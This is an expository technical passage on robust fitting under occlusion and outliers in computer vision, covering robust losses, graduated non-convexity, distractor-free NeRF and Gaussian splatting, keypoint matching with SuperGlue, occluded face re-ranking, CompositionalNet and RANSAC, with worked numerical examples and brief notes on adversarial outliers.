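Iteratively reweighted least squares minimises a robust loss by solving a series of easier problems. The program starts from a guess, computes the residuals, and gives each measurement the weight $w(r)$ from the table. It then solves a squared-error fit with those weights and repeats from the new estimate until the estimate stops changing.

We can fit the first five readings using the Geman-McClure loss with $c = 0.2$ metres. Starting from the mean of 1.7, the reading of 1.9 gets a weight of 0.64, each reading of 2.0 gets 0.41, the reading of 2.1 gets 0.25, and the branch gets 0.01. The weighted mean is 1.97. The next round gives 1.99, and after a few more the estimate settles at 2.00.

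If the program starts at 0.5 instead, the reading on the branch gets a weight of 1 and the four on the sign get less than 0.01 each. The weighted mean is 0.53, and further reweighting leaves it there, so the program has treated four of the five readings as outliers. A redescending loss can have several local minima, and reweighting finds the one near its start. The squared and Huber losses are convex, so when fitting a single distance, every local minimum is also a global minimum. Other fits, such as those of rotations, can have false local minima under any loss.

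One precaution is to start the fit from a robust estimate. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, prescribes starting from the median when using Barron's loss with $\alpha$ below 1. The median of five distances is easy to compute, but a six-dimensional pose has no equally simple starting value.

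Graduated non-convexity changes the loss during the fit. The program starts with a nearly squared loss, which has few false resting points, and makes it more robust in steps. For the Geman-McClure loss, *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) gives a weight that becomes, in the notation used here,

$$w(r) = \left(1 + \frac{r^2}{4\mu c^2}\right)^{-2}$$

A large $\mu$ makes all the weights nearly equal, and $\mu = 1$ gives back the original loss. Starting again from the bad guess of 0.5, the estimate moves to 1.63 after one round with $\mu = 100$, then to 1.87 after one with $\mu = 10$, and to 1.98 after one with $\mu = 1$, so the program is no longer stuck on the branch. If the program starts with all weights equal, it needs no initial guess, an advantage that *Bayesian Heuristics for Robust Spatial Perception* (2022) points out.

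The schedule can change the shape of the loss instead of its scale. Barron tested this on aligning two sets of 3D points, lowering $\alpha$ from 2 to −32 in steps. With the noisiest points, the average error was about 2% lower than with a schedule that changed the scale, and without noise the two schedules were equivalent. Jung, Hitchcox and Forbes (2023), in *An Adaptive Graduated Nonconvexity Loss Function for Robust Nonlinear Least-Squares Solutions*, combined graduated non-convexity with a loss whose shape adapts automatically. The combination performed about as well as losses designed for the purpose, so its main benefit is that nobody has to choose and tune a loss in advance.

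Graduated non-convexity often avoids bad resting points but can't guarantee it. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) proves that no efficient algorithm can find the outliers in every case, even approximately. The same paper reports that graduated non-convexity withstood 80–90% outliers on robot perception tasks. It can exceed the median's 50% limit because outliers do less harm when they disagree with one another. Suppose two of ten readings are 2.0 metres and the other eight are 3, 4, 5, up to 10. The median is 5.5, but a truncated loss with $c = 0.2$ is lowest at 2.0, the only value on which two readings agree. If three of the outliers had been 5.0 instead, the loss would have been lowest at 5.0.

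### Robust training does not give robust use

These losses affect an answer only during fitting. Training fits a network's parameters, and the residual is the difference between the network's output and the label. A robust loss limits how far wrong labels can distort those parameters. After training, a feed-forward network computes its answer in a single pass, without minimising any loss. If its last step averages the five depth readings, it will output 1.7 whichever loss was used in training. It discounts the branch only if it has learned to, for example from occluded training images with correct labels.

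Heavily occluded images tend to produce large errors, at least early in training, so a redescending loss may give them little weight. An engineer who adds them to make a network robust could therefore weaken their effect by also choosing a very robust loss.

A robust loss does help at test time if the system fits parameters to each new image. *Optimal Pose and Shape Estimation for Category-level 3D Object Perception* (2021) describes a system that fits an object's pose and shape to measured points, using a truncated loss and graduated non-convexity. A false point on an occluder does no harm if the algorithm identifies it and gives it a weight of 0. Random sample consensus, another common approach, fits many small random subsets of the points and keeps the fit that agrees with the most points.

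In an early example of robustness in training, Belagiannis and colleagues trained a convolutional network to output the positions of a person's joints, using either the squared loss or Tukey's loss. Because a new network makes large errors everywhere, they multiplied the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 7 for the first 50 updates so that Tukey's loss would not discard too many examples. Compared with the squared loss, Tukey's loss reduced the average error in pixels by about 12% on two sets of photographs and about 8% on two others. On one set, it matched the squared loss's best result 20 times faster.

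The outliers that Belagiannis and colleagues considered were training examples with careless labels or rare body poses. Careless labels should get less weight, but rare poses are valid data, and average accuracy over all images does not show whether the network got worse at them. The results for individual body parts suggest uneven gains. On photographs of volleyball players, the share of parts located correctly rose from 78.7% to 81.7% overall but fell from 90.4% to 86.4% for upper legs. The researchers did not report separate results for occluded people.

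In Barron's test on driving scenes, a network learned to estimate depth from single photographs by training on pairs of views of the same scene instead of depth labels. During training, a program warped one view to match the other using the estimated depth. A pixel hidden in one view has no true match, so it acts as an outlier.

| Loss | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original absolute loss on pixels | 0.398 |
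| General loss, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.349 |
| General loss, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.356 |
| General loss, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.350 |
| General loss, $\alpha$ lowered from 2 to 0 | 0.341 |
| General loss, $\alpha$ learned separately for each component | 0.332 |

The general loss in this test compared wavelet components instead of separate pixels. These components describe an image as patterns of different sizes. With $\alpha = 1$, the general loss is almost the same as the original absolute loss, so most of the improvement from 0.398 to 0.356 probably came from the wavelets. Robustness alone did not help much, since the squared loss ($\alpha = 2$) did as well as the Cauchy loss ($\alpha = 0$). The further improvement to 0.332 came from adapting the shape parameter $\alpha$ to each component.

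### Reconstructing a scene while people walk through it

In scene reconstruction, the program fits its model to the same photographs that contain the occluders, so training and use are not separate stages. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that stores a single scene. For any point in space and viewing direction, it outputs a colour and a density, and a program combines these along the line of sight to each pixel to produce an image. Engineers train the network on photographs from known camera positions until the rendered images match the photographs. It can then show the scene from new positions.

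Fitting a NeRF to photographs works only if the scene stays still. Because a NeRF can give a point a different colour in each direction, which it needs for reflections, it can also reproduce a pedestrian as a coloured cloud visible from one camera. In *RobustNeRF*, Sabour, Vora and colleagues (2023) treated such distractors as outliers. They first tried standard robust losses but found no setting that worked, because halfway through training, fine texture that the network has not yet learned produces residuals as large as a pedestrian does. A strongly robust loss removed both the texture and the pedestrian, while a milder one left traces of the pedestrian.

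Their solution uses the fact that distractors usually cover connected areas, while errors on fine texture are thin or scattered. At each update, the program assigns weights of 0 or 1 in three steps:

1. It keeps the pixels whose residual is no larger than the median and discards the rest.
2. It restores a discarded pixel if at least half of the 3 × 3 block around it was kept.
3. It looks at the 16 × 16 pixels around each 8 × 8 patch, and keeps the whole patch if at least 60% of them were kept.

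The network then learns only from the kept pixels, and the program recomputes the weights from the new residuals. Over time, the weights come to exclude the distractors, without labels marking their locations.

Sabour and colleagues measured the result on new views without distractors, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB means about half the squared error. The table shows one scene that a robot arm photographed.

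| Training | PSNR | Updates needed to reach 30 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 22.97 dB | Not reached |
| Step 1 only | 18.21 dB | Not reached |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 30.01 dB | 250,000 |
| All three steps | 30.75 dB | 70,000 |
| Photographs without distractors | 32.55 dB | 25,000 |

Discarding half of the pixels removed the distractors, but it also removed so much fine texture that the squared error was three times as high as when fitting with the squared loss. Nearly all the benefit came from the second step, which uses the shape of the outliers as well as their size, while the third step mainly saved time.

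In another scene, Sabour and colleagues increased the share of photographs that contained distractors. Reconstruction quality fell from 33 to 25 dB with ordinary training but stayed above 31 dB with RobustNeRF. When there were no distractors, RobustNeRF was slightly worse and slower than ordinary training because it still discarded valid pixels.

D²NeRF instead models the distractors separately and then removes them. It could handle scenes with one to three moving objects, but left clouds in scenes with 100 to 150. *MVFusion-GS* (2026) describes newer work that uses both approaches, much of which replaces the NeRF with 3D Gaussian splatting. Splatting represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs, which a computer can draw in real time.

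### Later methods based on Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting starts with a sparse set of blobs and splits or copies them where the image needs more detail. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *RobustSplat* that many of the new blobs reproduced passers-by. Adding no blobs at all gave results comparable to those of an earlier robust method, but left areas with few blobs blurred. They therefore delayed adding blobs until update 10,000 of 30,000, when the fixed parts of the scene were largely in place.

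RobustSplat also trains a small network to mask the distractors. It trains this network by comparing each photograph with the rendered image, both in colour and features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. Early in the fit, the rendered image is blurred everywhere, so a detailed comparison would mark much of the fixed scene as moving. RobustSplat therefore compares small versions of the images first and switches to larger ones when growth begins.

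On six scenes from the NeRF On-the-go collection, plain splatting averaged 19.1 dB. Adding the mask raised the average to 22.3 dB, then delaying growth raised it to 22.9 dB, and starting with small images raised it to 23.2 dB. Most of the gain came from masking, which earlier methods already used. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 22.9 dB. *RobustSplat++* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to scenes where the lighting also changes.

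*3DGS-HPC* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) returned to simple square patches. Several earlier methods had used pretrained networks to divide each image into objects, which can put a pedestrian's shadow in the same region as the pavement. The paper compared two error measures on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Colour differences miss a black coat in front of a dark forest, while differences in pretrained features can be large on a plain wall that is only slightly blurred.

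The program uses both colour and feature errors to choose which patches to keep. It fits two bell curves to the colour errors of all patches and treats the patches in the curve with the lower mean as the fixed scene. It then selects the same share of patches by feature error, so if 83% belong to that curve, it selects the 83% with the smallest feature errors. It keeps only the patches that are in both groups. On scenes from NeRF On-the-go, this averaged 23.86 dB, compared with 22.83 dB using colour alone and 23.40 dB using features alone. On the four RobustNeRF scenes, colour alone did just as well, with 29.82 dB compared with 29.81 dB for the combined method.

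Using coarse patches does little harm, because a piece of wall that the program discards in one photograph is usually visible in another. Chen and colleagues tested this with hand-drawn masks. Exact outlines gave 29.66 dB and the same masks converted to patches gave 29.93 dB, but misclassifying 10% of the patches lowered the score to 29.35 dB.

### Large, coherent and chosen outliers

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues pasted random coloured patches over more than half of every training photograph. Plain splatting scored 15.93 dB, their method 24.85 dB, and splatting with the true masks 28.84 dB. The method tolerated a majority of outliers because the patches varied from photograph to photograph while the scene stayed the same. If the same patch had covered the same wall in every photograph, the residuals would not have revealed it, and the program would have reconstructed it as part of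 the wall.

With a single image, there are no other views to compare. Standard robust losses treat each residual separately, as if errors fell on random pixels, but a van parked in front of the object produces thousands of neighbouring outliers that all fit one flat surface. If the van covers most of the object, a method that searches for a surface may select the van and reject the visible part of the object. Identifying which pixels belong to the object requires outside information, such as its known shape or colour.

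RobustNeRF relies on outliers being connected, so it is less suited to small ones. Its second step treats thin or scattered errors as probable texture and restores them to the fit, so it may also restore small objects such as falling leaves. Sabour and colleagues leave very small distractors to future work.

An attacker can choose outliers to exploit the loss. Suppose the system uses a truncated loss with $c = 0.4$ metres and the attacker controls only the fifth depth reading. A value of 0.5 gets no weight, and the estimate stays at 2.0. A value of 1.6 falls within the limit and gets full weight, which moves the estimate to 1.92, so the smaller error has the larger effect. An attacker who controls one reading in five can move this estimate by only about 9 centimetres, but one who controls three can move it anywhere by making them agree.

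A robust loss limits the influence of individual readings only once they enter the fit. If an adversarial patch makes a network produce mostly false but consistent readings, the fit can follow them instead of the correct ones. Some defences limit influence earlier, by clipping the network's features or bounding each image region's vote.

### Valid data that look like outliers

The opposite error is discarding something real because it is hard to fit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the program sometimes removed a pair of black shoes that few photographs showed, or a reflection in the floor that changed with the camera's position. Both produce large residuals because, like a pedestrian, each appears in only a few views. They expect this problem to persist as long as reconstruction error is the main sign of a distractor.

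Waiting longer before discarding anything gives the model time to learn rarely seen objects, but also to learn the distractors. Chen and colleagues wait for 500 updates by default and found that the model could memorise distractors if they waited for more than 1,000.

When there are few photographs of a scene, almost every part of it appears in only a few images. *Sparse View Distractor-Free Gaussian Splatting* (2026) used four, six or eight training views of each scene. It gave the program prior information about likely distractors and changed the warm-up period. These changes improved one earlier method by 1 to 4 dB, even when both versions started from the same estimate of the scene's geometry.

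## Matching visible parts and points

A robust loss can discard a pixel that does not fit the model, but the program must first choose which part of the model to compare it with. This is difficult when an object is half hidden, because some parts of the model have no counterpart in the image and some parts of the image have none in the model. A matching method therefore needs to be able to leave parts of both unmatched.

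### Why comparing whole templates fails

Template matching slides a stored picture of the object across a photograph and compares all the pixels at each position. Suppose a template of a sign has four pixels with brightnesses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a new photograph, a pale poster covers half of the sign, and its pixels now have brightnesses of 1.1, 2.1, 9.0 and 9.5. Those of a grey wall nearby are 2.60, 2.62, 2.64 and 2.66. The sum of squared differences from the template is 66.3 for the sign and 4.9 for the wall, so the program chooses the wall.

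A truncated loss with $c = 1$ would correct this, since the sign would then score 1.01 and the wall 1.26. But as Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016), in *Best-Buddies Similarity*, point out, robust measures of this kind still compare pixels at the same position in the template and the image. They fail if the object has bent or turned. Their alternative treats the template $P$ and the image window $Q$ as two sets of points, each with a position and a colour or a vector of network features. Two points are "best buddies" if each is the other's nearest neighbour in the opposite set. The similarity is the number of such pairs divided by the size of the smaller set:

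$$\text{BBS}(P,Q) = \frac{\text{number of best-buddy pairs}}{\min(N_P, N_Q)}$$

In the example, using brightness alone, 1 pairs with 1.1 and 2 pairs with 2.1. The two poster pixels are both nearest to 4, but 4 is nearest to 2.1, so they stay unmatched. The sign scores 2/4 = 0.5. On the wall, only 3 and 2.66 are each other's nearest values, so the wall scores 0.25 and the program now selects the sign. Because the method counts pairs and ignores the distances between them, a very odd pixel lowers the score no more than a slightly odd one.

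Oron and colleagues simulated two point sets with the same foreground distribution and different backgrounds. When the foreground and background were well separated, 95% of the best-buddy points belonged to the foreground, compared with 60% when they overlapped heavily. They also proved that, for points on a line, two points are most likely to be best buddies when both sets come from the same distribution.

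The method finds where an object is, but it does not reliably match each point on the object to the correct point in the image. In one demonstration, Oron and colleagues used a duck from a photograph as the template, then erased that duck from the photograph. The method matched the template to the next duck in the picture. This is useful for finding any duck, but it would be an error for a program that had to follow one particular duck or measure its pose.

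### A bin for points without a partner

Measuring a pose requires matching individual points. A program usually starts from keypoints, distinctive points such as corners, and describes the surroundings of each with a vector. In *SuperGlue*, Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues (2019) trained a network to match the keypoints of two images under the constraints that each keypoint has at most one partner in the other image and that some have none, because the point is hidden there or the detector missed it.

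SuperGlue first uses attention to update each keypoint's description with information from other keypoints. Its layers alternate between keypoints in the same image and those in the other image, so the description of a window corner can come to include the door beside it. The network then scores every possible pair of keypoints across the two images by the dot product of their final vectors. This gives a table with a row for each of the $M$ keypoints in one image and a column for each of the $N$ keypoints in the other.

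To allow for hidden points, SuperGlue adds one more row and one more column, which Sarlin and colleagues call dustbins, and fills them with a single learned score $z$. Each keypoint has one unit of matching weight to distribute among the keypoints of the other image and the dustbin. The dustbins have room for every keypoint, so nothing forces a match. The program looks for the assignment $\bar{\mathbf P}$ with the highest total score:

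$$\max_{\bar{\mathbf P}} \sum_{i,j} \bar S_{ij}\,\bar P_{ij}$$

This is a form of optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. If every weight had to be 0 or 1, a pair would be worth matching only when its score exceeded $z$. SuperGlue allows fractional weights so that it can be trained by gradient descent. It replaces each score with its exponential, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the required totals. This is called the Sinkhorn algorithm.

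Suppose that image A shows the top and bottom corners of a sign, while in image B a leaf hides the bottom corner. The top corner in A scores 6 with the top corner in B and 0 with the leaf, the bottom corner scores 3 and 1, and $z = 2$. Without dustbins, the best one-to-one assignment matches the bottom corner to the leaf. With dustbins, the Sinkhorn algorithm gives these weights:

| | Top corner in B | Leaf in B | Unmatched |
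|---|---|---|---|
| Top corner in A | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Bottom corner in A | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Sarlin and colleagues keep matches with a weight above 0.2, so the program would accept the top corner and reject the leaf. They trained the network on image pairs whose known geometry shows which keypoints have no counterpart. The loss penalises both matching those keypoints and missing true pairs, so the network learns $z$ along with its other parameters. Matching one pair of indoor images took 69 milliseconds on a graphics card of the time.

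### Comparing occluded faces patch by patch

A face identification system compares a new photograph, the query, with a gallery of known people. It usually reduces each face to a single vector and ranks the gallery by the angle between vectors, so a surgical mask affects the whole comparison. *DeepFace-EMD* (Phan and Nguyen, 2021) keeps this ranking as a first stage, then compares the query with the top 100 candidates patch by patch.

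The second stage uses the earth mover's distance, another form of optimal transport. Each patch $i$ of the query has a weight $w_i$, each patch $j$ of the gallery face has a weight $v_j$, and both sets of weights sum to one. The distance $d_{ij}$ between two patches is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The program finds the flow $f_{ij}$ that moves all the weight from one face to the other at the lowest cost:

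$$\text{EMD} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = w_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = v_j$$

Unlike SuperGlue, this method has no bin for unmatched patches, so all the weight on a mask must be matched to patches of the other face. Phan and Nguyen reduce the problem by giving little weight to patches that don't resemble the other face. In their default scheme, a patch's weight is proportional to the product of its features with the average features of the other face, or zero if the product is negative. A mask therefore gets almost no weight when the other face is uncovered. The mouth in the gallery photograph also gets little, because the masked query contains nothing like it. The final score combines the patch distance with the original whole-face distance in a ratio of 7 to 3.

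The table shows how often the top-ranked photograph was of the right person for two existing face networks, which Phan and Nguyen did not retrain. They used a program to draw the masks and sunglasses onto the photographs.

| Query faces (CALFW collection) | ArcFace | ArcFace re-ranked | FaceNet | FaceNet re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 96.8% | 99.9% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Sunglasses | 51.1% | 55.0% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
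| Random crops | 79.1% | 92.6% | 79.5% | 85.7% |

Re-ranking helped in every case, but it added only about 4 points with sunglasses. In this collection, the networks depended heavily on the eyes, and comparing the remaining patches recovered little of what was missing.

The weighting scheme mattered less than the patch comparison. In a test on crops from another collection, LFW, ArcFace alone identified 87.4% of the faces. Re-ranking raised this to 96.2% with the default weights and 96.3% with equal weights for all patches. This test was easier than most real uses because the gallery included the uncropped original of every query, so the program could succeed by finding the same photograph, without recognising the person in a different one.

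Phan and Nguyen also compared matching with the usual remedy of training on occluded images. On MLFW, a separate set of masked faces, ArcFace identified 39.8%. Fine-tuning it with about 415,000 masked training images raised this to 41.6%, while re-ranking with the original network raised it to 48.2%. Doing both gave 46.2%, so fine-tuning slightly reduced the benefit of re-ranking. Even the best result is far below the scores for masks in the table, which shows that results depend heavily on which masked photographs are used.

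Patch matching, the second stage, only reorders the first stage's top 100 candidates, so it cannot find the right person if the first stage left them out. Applying it to the whole gallery would avoid this limit, but Phan and Nguyen found that this took about 12 times as long and was less accurate than using both stages.

### CompositionalNet: a template with an occluder option

A classifier compares an image with what it has learned about each class, not with a second photograph. CompositionalNet, which Kortylewski and colleagues designed for occluded objects, stores this knowledge as templates made of parts. It keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and replaces the final classification layers.

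The convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, which CompositionalNet rescales to length one. Before training the new layers, a program clusters the vectors from all the training images. Each cluster centre $\mu_k$ then represents a kind of part, although nobody has labelled any parts. Some centres respond to the top of a bicycle wheel, for example, and others to the tail fin of an aircraft. The likelihood of a feature vector $f_i$ under part $k$ rises with its similarity to the centre:

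$$p(f_i \mid k) = \frac{e^{\sigma \mu_k \cdot f_i}}{Z}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed number that sets how closely a feature must match, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

For each class $y$, a spatial template records which parts to expect at each position $i$. The template for a car seen from the side, for instance, expects wheels near the lower corners. Its coefficients $\alpha_{i,k,y}$ sum to one over the parts, and the likelihood of the features at that position is

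$$E_{i,y} = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k,y}\; p(f_i \mid k)$$

A car looks different from different viewpoints, so the network learns four templates for each class. It does this by grouping training images with similar arrangements of parts, which separates the main viewpoints without viewpoint labels.

CompositionalNet also has five occluder models. They use the same parts, but their coefficients do not depend on position, because a branch or a wall can appear anywhere. A program learns them from photographs that contain none of the objects of interest. Some come to represent plain surfaces and others texture. $O_i$ is the highest likelihood that any of them gives to the features at position $i$.

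At each position, the network uses either the object template or the occluder model, whichever explains the features better. Leaving out the fixed prior probability of occlusion, the score of a template is

$$s_y = \sum_i \max\left(\log E_{i,y},\; \log O_i\right)$$

Each class takes the score of its best template, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The positions where the occluder model fits better than the template form a rough map of what is in front of the object.

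The next table shows why the occluder option helps. The correct class fits three visible positions well and two occluded ones very badly, while a rival class fits all five moderately badly. The occluder model gives a log-likelihood of −4 at all five positions.

| | True class | Rival | True class with occluder option | Rival with occluder option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 visible positions | −1 | −3.9 | −1 | −3.9 |
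| Each of 2 occluded positions | −9 | −3.9 | −4 | −3.9 |
| Total | −21 | −19.5 | −11 | −19.5 |

The rival wins without the occluder option because two bad positions outweigh three good ones. With the option, the true class can lose at most 4 at any position, and it wins easily.

This is a truncated loss. If the loss at each position is the negative log-likelihood, choosing the better of the two explanations replaces $\ell_i$ with $\min(\ell_i, 4)$. Kortylewski and colleagues note the close relation to robust statistics in their longer paper on the method. In the actual network, the limit varies by position because $O_i$ depends on the features. A patch that looks like a typical background surface fits the occluder model well, so treating it as an occluder adds less to a class's loss.

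Ordinary training would not preserve this behaviour. The training loss therefore includes terms for how accurately the part centres and templates describe the features, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The template term excludes positions that the network has marked as occluded. In a version built on ResNeXt, removing both terms lowered average accuracy on artificially occluded vehicles from 94.1% to 84.4%. Without them, the new layers improved on an ordinary ResNeXt, which scored 83.4%, by only one percentage point.

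### Results on vehicles and on wider collections

In the original experiments, Kortylewski and colleagues trained on unoccluded vehicles and tested on vehicles partly covered by white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects. VGG-16 averaged 83.6% across all these conditions, and the best CompositionalNet built on it averaged 95.4%. When cut-out objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle, they scored 62.2% and 88.4%. The two networks were equally accurate on unoccluded vehicles, at about 99%.

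They also tested vehicles behind real occluders, cropped from the COCO collection of everyday photographs. The next table combines results from both papers. "Pasted occluders" means that the training images also included vehicles with the four kinds of artificial occluder.

| Network | Training images | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Unoccluded | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
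| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 | Unoccluded | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| ResNeXt | Unoccluded | 99.5% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 73.9% |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | Unoccluded | 99.0% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16 | Pasted occluders | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 | Pasted occluders | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| ResNeXt | Pasted occluders | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
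| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | Pasted occluders | 99.0% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 91.8% |

Under heavy occlusion, the advantage is 23 points for VGG-16 and 18 for ResNeXt when the networks train without occluded images. It shrinks to 10 and 3 points when both kinds of network train with pasted occluders. The last column covers only 73 photographs, so a difference of 3 points is about two photographs. For these vehicles, an engineer who can generate occluded training images and use a strong network gains little from the more complicated design.

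The advantage also narrowed as the number of classes grew. Kortylewski and colleagues pasted objects onto ImageNet photographs and compared CompositionalNet with a ResNeXt trained on images with blank squares. With 25 classes and 60–80% of the object hidden, CompositionalNet scored 31.3% and ResNeXt 20.7%. With 100 classes, the better of two CompositionalNets scored 16.0% and ResNeXt 10.5%. On unoccluded images from the 100 classes, CompositionalNet scored nearly 3 points lower than ResNeXt.

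CompositionalNet lost its advantage on IRUO, which has more varied scenes and classes. In the full test set that Kassaw and colleagues used, it recognised 32.1% of objects that were more than half hidden, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16. It was already 8.8 points behind on fully visible objects, so most of this 10.9-point gap was present without occlusion. That supports their view that the variety was the cause, and suggests that the templates described these classes poorly even when the objects were fully visible.

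Animals, which make up most of IRUO, are probably difficult for the method. A bus seen from the side always has its wheels in about the same places, while a cat may be curled up, stretched out or climbing. Four fixed templates per class cannot represent many poses, and a visible paw in an unexpected place may fit the occluder model better than any of the templates. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that better modelling of flexible bodies would improve the method.

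CompositionalNets built on VGG-16 located occluders more accurately than those built on ResNet-50 or ResNeXt, but they did not always classify better. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that the features of stronger networks change less when something covers part of an object. This helps classification but makes occluded and unoccluded positions harder to tell apart. An accurate occluder map does not guarantee a correct label, so an engineer should measure occluder localization and classification separately.

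### Finding the whole box from visible parts

A spatial template works only if the program places it correctly over the object. Standard two-stage detectors propose boxes that often enclose only the visible part of an object. If a van hides the back half of a car, the box is centred on the front half, and a template centred on that box places the front wheel in the wrong position.

Kortylewski and colleagues therefore used the visible parts to estimate where the whole object is. They learned additional templates for the features around the object's centre and two opposite corners of its box. At each position in the image, the program calculates how well the surrounding features fit each template, so a visible front wheel and headlight can indicate where the hidden rear corner should be. The two corner positions with the highest likelihoods define the box.

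Using part-based voting instead of ordinary box proposals raised CompositionalNet's AP@0.5 from 38.6% to 54.4% on COCO vehicles that were 60–80% hidden. Faster R-CNN, a standard two-stage detector, reached 45.6% after training with pasted occluders.

Those two CompositionalNets did not use the object's surroundings. Kortylewski and colleagues also trained versions with separate templates for the object and its context, and set the weight of the context by hand. With 60–80% of the object hidden, AP@0.5 was 40.4% when context and object had equal weight and 59.6% when context had a weight of 0.2. Context helped when its weight was low, but a detector that gives it too much weight may report an aeroplane wherever there is blue sky, because a heavily occluded object provides little evidence.

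### From matches to a pose

A pose estimator needs to know where particular points of the object are, including some that it cannot see. In keypoint voting, engineers first choose a few points on a 3D model of the object, such as the corners of a sign. They train a network to output, at each pixel of the visible surface, the direction in the image from that pixel to each chosen point. The estimation then has four steps:

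1. The program picks two visible pixels and finds where their lines towards one chosen point cross.
2. It counts how many other pixels have directions that agree with this crossing.
3. It repeats this with other pairs of pixels, keeps the location with the most votes, and does the same for every chosen point.
4. It computes the rotation and shift that best project the points of the 3D model onto these locations.

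Suppose leaves hide one corner of a sign. The network predicts that the corner lies diagonally up and to the right of a visible pixel at (0, 0), and straight up from another at (10, 0). Lines drawn in these directions cross at (10, 10), the estimated position of the corner. If the network mistakes a leaf pixel for part of the sign, the direction it predicts from that pixel will usually point elsewhere and be outvoted.

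Voting becomes less precise as less of the object is visible. A 2-degree error in a direction shifts the estimate by about 3.5 pixels at a distance of 100 pixels. If the visible pixels are all close together, their lines are almost parallel, and a small error moves the point where they cross a long way. Errors at neighbouring pixels also tend to be the same because the pixels' receptive fields overlap, so a thousand agreeing votes are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent measurements.

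Other systems match image points directly to the 3D model, or to another photograph whose camera position is known. Even a good matcher returns some false matches, so most systems then run random sample consensus (RANSAC). The program randomly draws the smallest set of matches that determines the pose, computes the pose, and counts how many of the remaining matches fit it to within a few pixels. After many draws, it keeps the pose that fits the most matches and recomputes it from all of those matches. Three matches between image points and a 3D model can leave up to four possible poses, so the program often needs a fourth match to choose among them.

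The number of draws depends on the share $w$ of matches that are correct. If each draw uses $s$ matches, all of them are correct with probability $w^s$. The probability that all $N$ draws include at least one false match is $(1-w^s)^N$. For a probability $p$ of at least one clean draw, the program needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^s)}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $s = 4$, $N$ is 72 if half the matches are correct and 2,876 if only a fifth are. Occlusion and clutter both lower $w$, so a matcher that rejects hidden points, as SuperGlue does, can greatly reduce $N$. $N$ also falls when each draw needs fewer matches. With $s = 3$ and a fifth of the matches correct, it is 574.

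The formula assumes that one clean draw is enough for a good pose, but even correct matches are off by a pixel or so. If only one corner of the sign is visible, four correct matches there may still give a badly tilted pose, with no matches elsewhere on the sign to correct it. The calculated $N$ is therefore a minimum.

### When false matches agree with each other

RANSAC is reliable only if the false matches imply different poses. Repeated structure can make them imply the same one. Suppose a building has a row of ten identical windows, and one photograph shows windows 1 to 8 while another shows windows 3 to 10. The correct alignment pairs the six windows that appear in both. A false alignment pairs the visible windows in order, starting with the first in each photograph, which gives eight pairs that fit a single pose perfectly. RANSAC would choose the false alignment because it has more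 pairs, and more draws would make RANSAC more likely to find it.

The constraints used in matching do not prevent this error. The false alignment is one-to-one, and since the windows are identical, the falsely matched pairs could all be mutual nearest neighbours. The ratio test, a traditional filter, discards a match if the second-best candidate is almost as good as the best. Here it would reject both the false matches and the true ones, leaving nothing to align.

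Context can help distinguish windows that look alike. If a door is beside window 5, a network like SuperGlue can include the door in its descriptions of nearby windows, so window 5 no longer looks like window 7. Occlusion makes this harder, because a tree in front of the door hides the one feature that distinguishes the windows. Clutter can cause the same problem by adding a second copy of the object, as when two identical stop signs stand at a junction and the nearer one is half hidden. All the matches may then fall on the wrong sign and be consistent with its pose.

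A program can at least detect some of these cases. After finding the best pose, it can search for the next-best pose that is clearly different and compare how many matches support each. Close counts, such as eight and six, indicate an ambiguous scene, but eighty and six do not. If the scene is ambiguous, the program can report both poses or wait for a photograph from another angle.

### Matching under attack

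Evidence about matching on adversarial images is limited. Phan and Nguyen used 4,069 face photographs from TALFW, an existing collection of images with small pixel changes designed to fool face verification systems. Re-ranking by patches raised the share of correct identifications for three face networks, from 93.5% to 96.6% for ArcFace, from 96.5% to 99.1% for CosFace, and from 95.3% to 97.3% for FaceNet.

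The attack was non-adaptive, since the images were not optimised against the patch comparison. It was also weak, because the networks were more than 93% accurate even without the patch comparison. As in the cropping test, the gallery included the original photographs, which made the task easier. The small changes to the images were not adversarial patches, so the result does not show how the method would perform against a printed pattern on a mask.

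The weighting rule gives a patch little weight if it looks unlike the other face, which works well for a plain surgical mask. An attacker who knew the rule could try to exploit it by wearing a mask printed with features typical of another person's face. Such a mask could receive a high weight when the system compares the attacker with that person. Equal weights would stop the printed mask from gaining extra weight but would also give a plain mask more influence.

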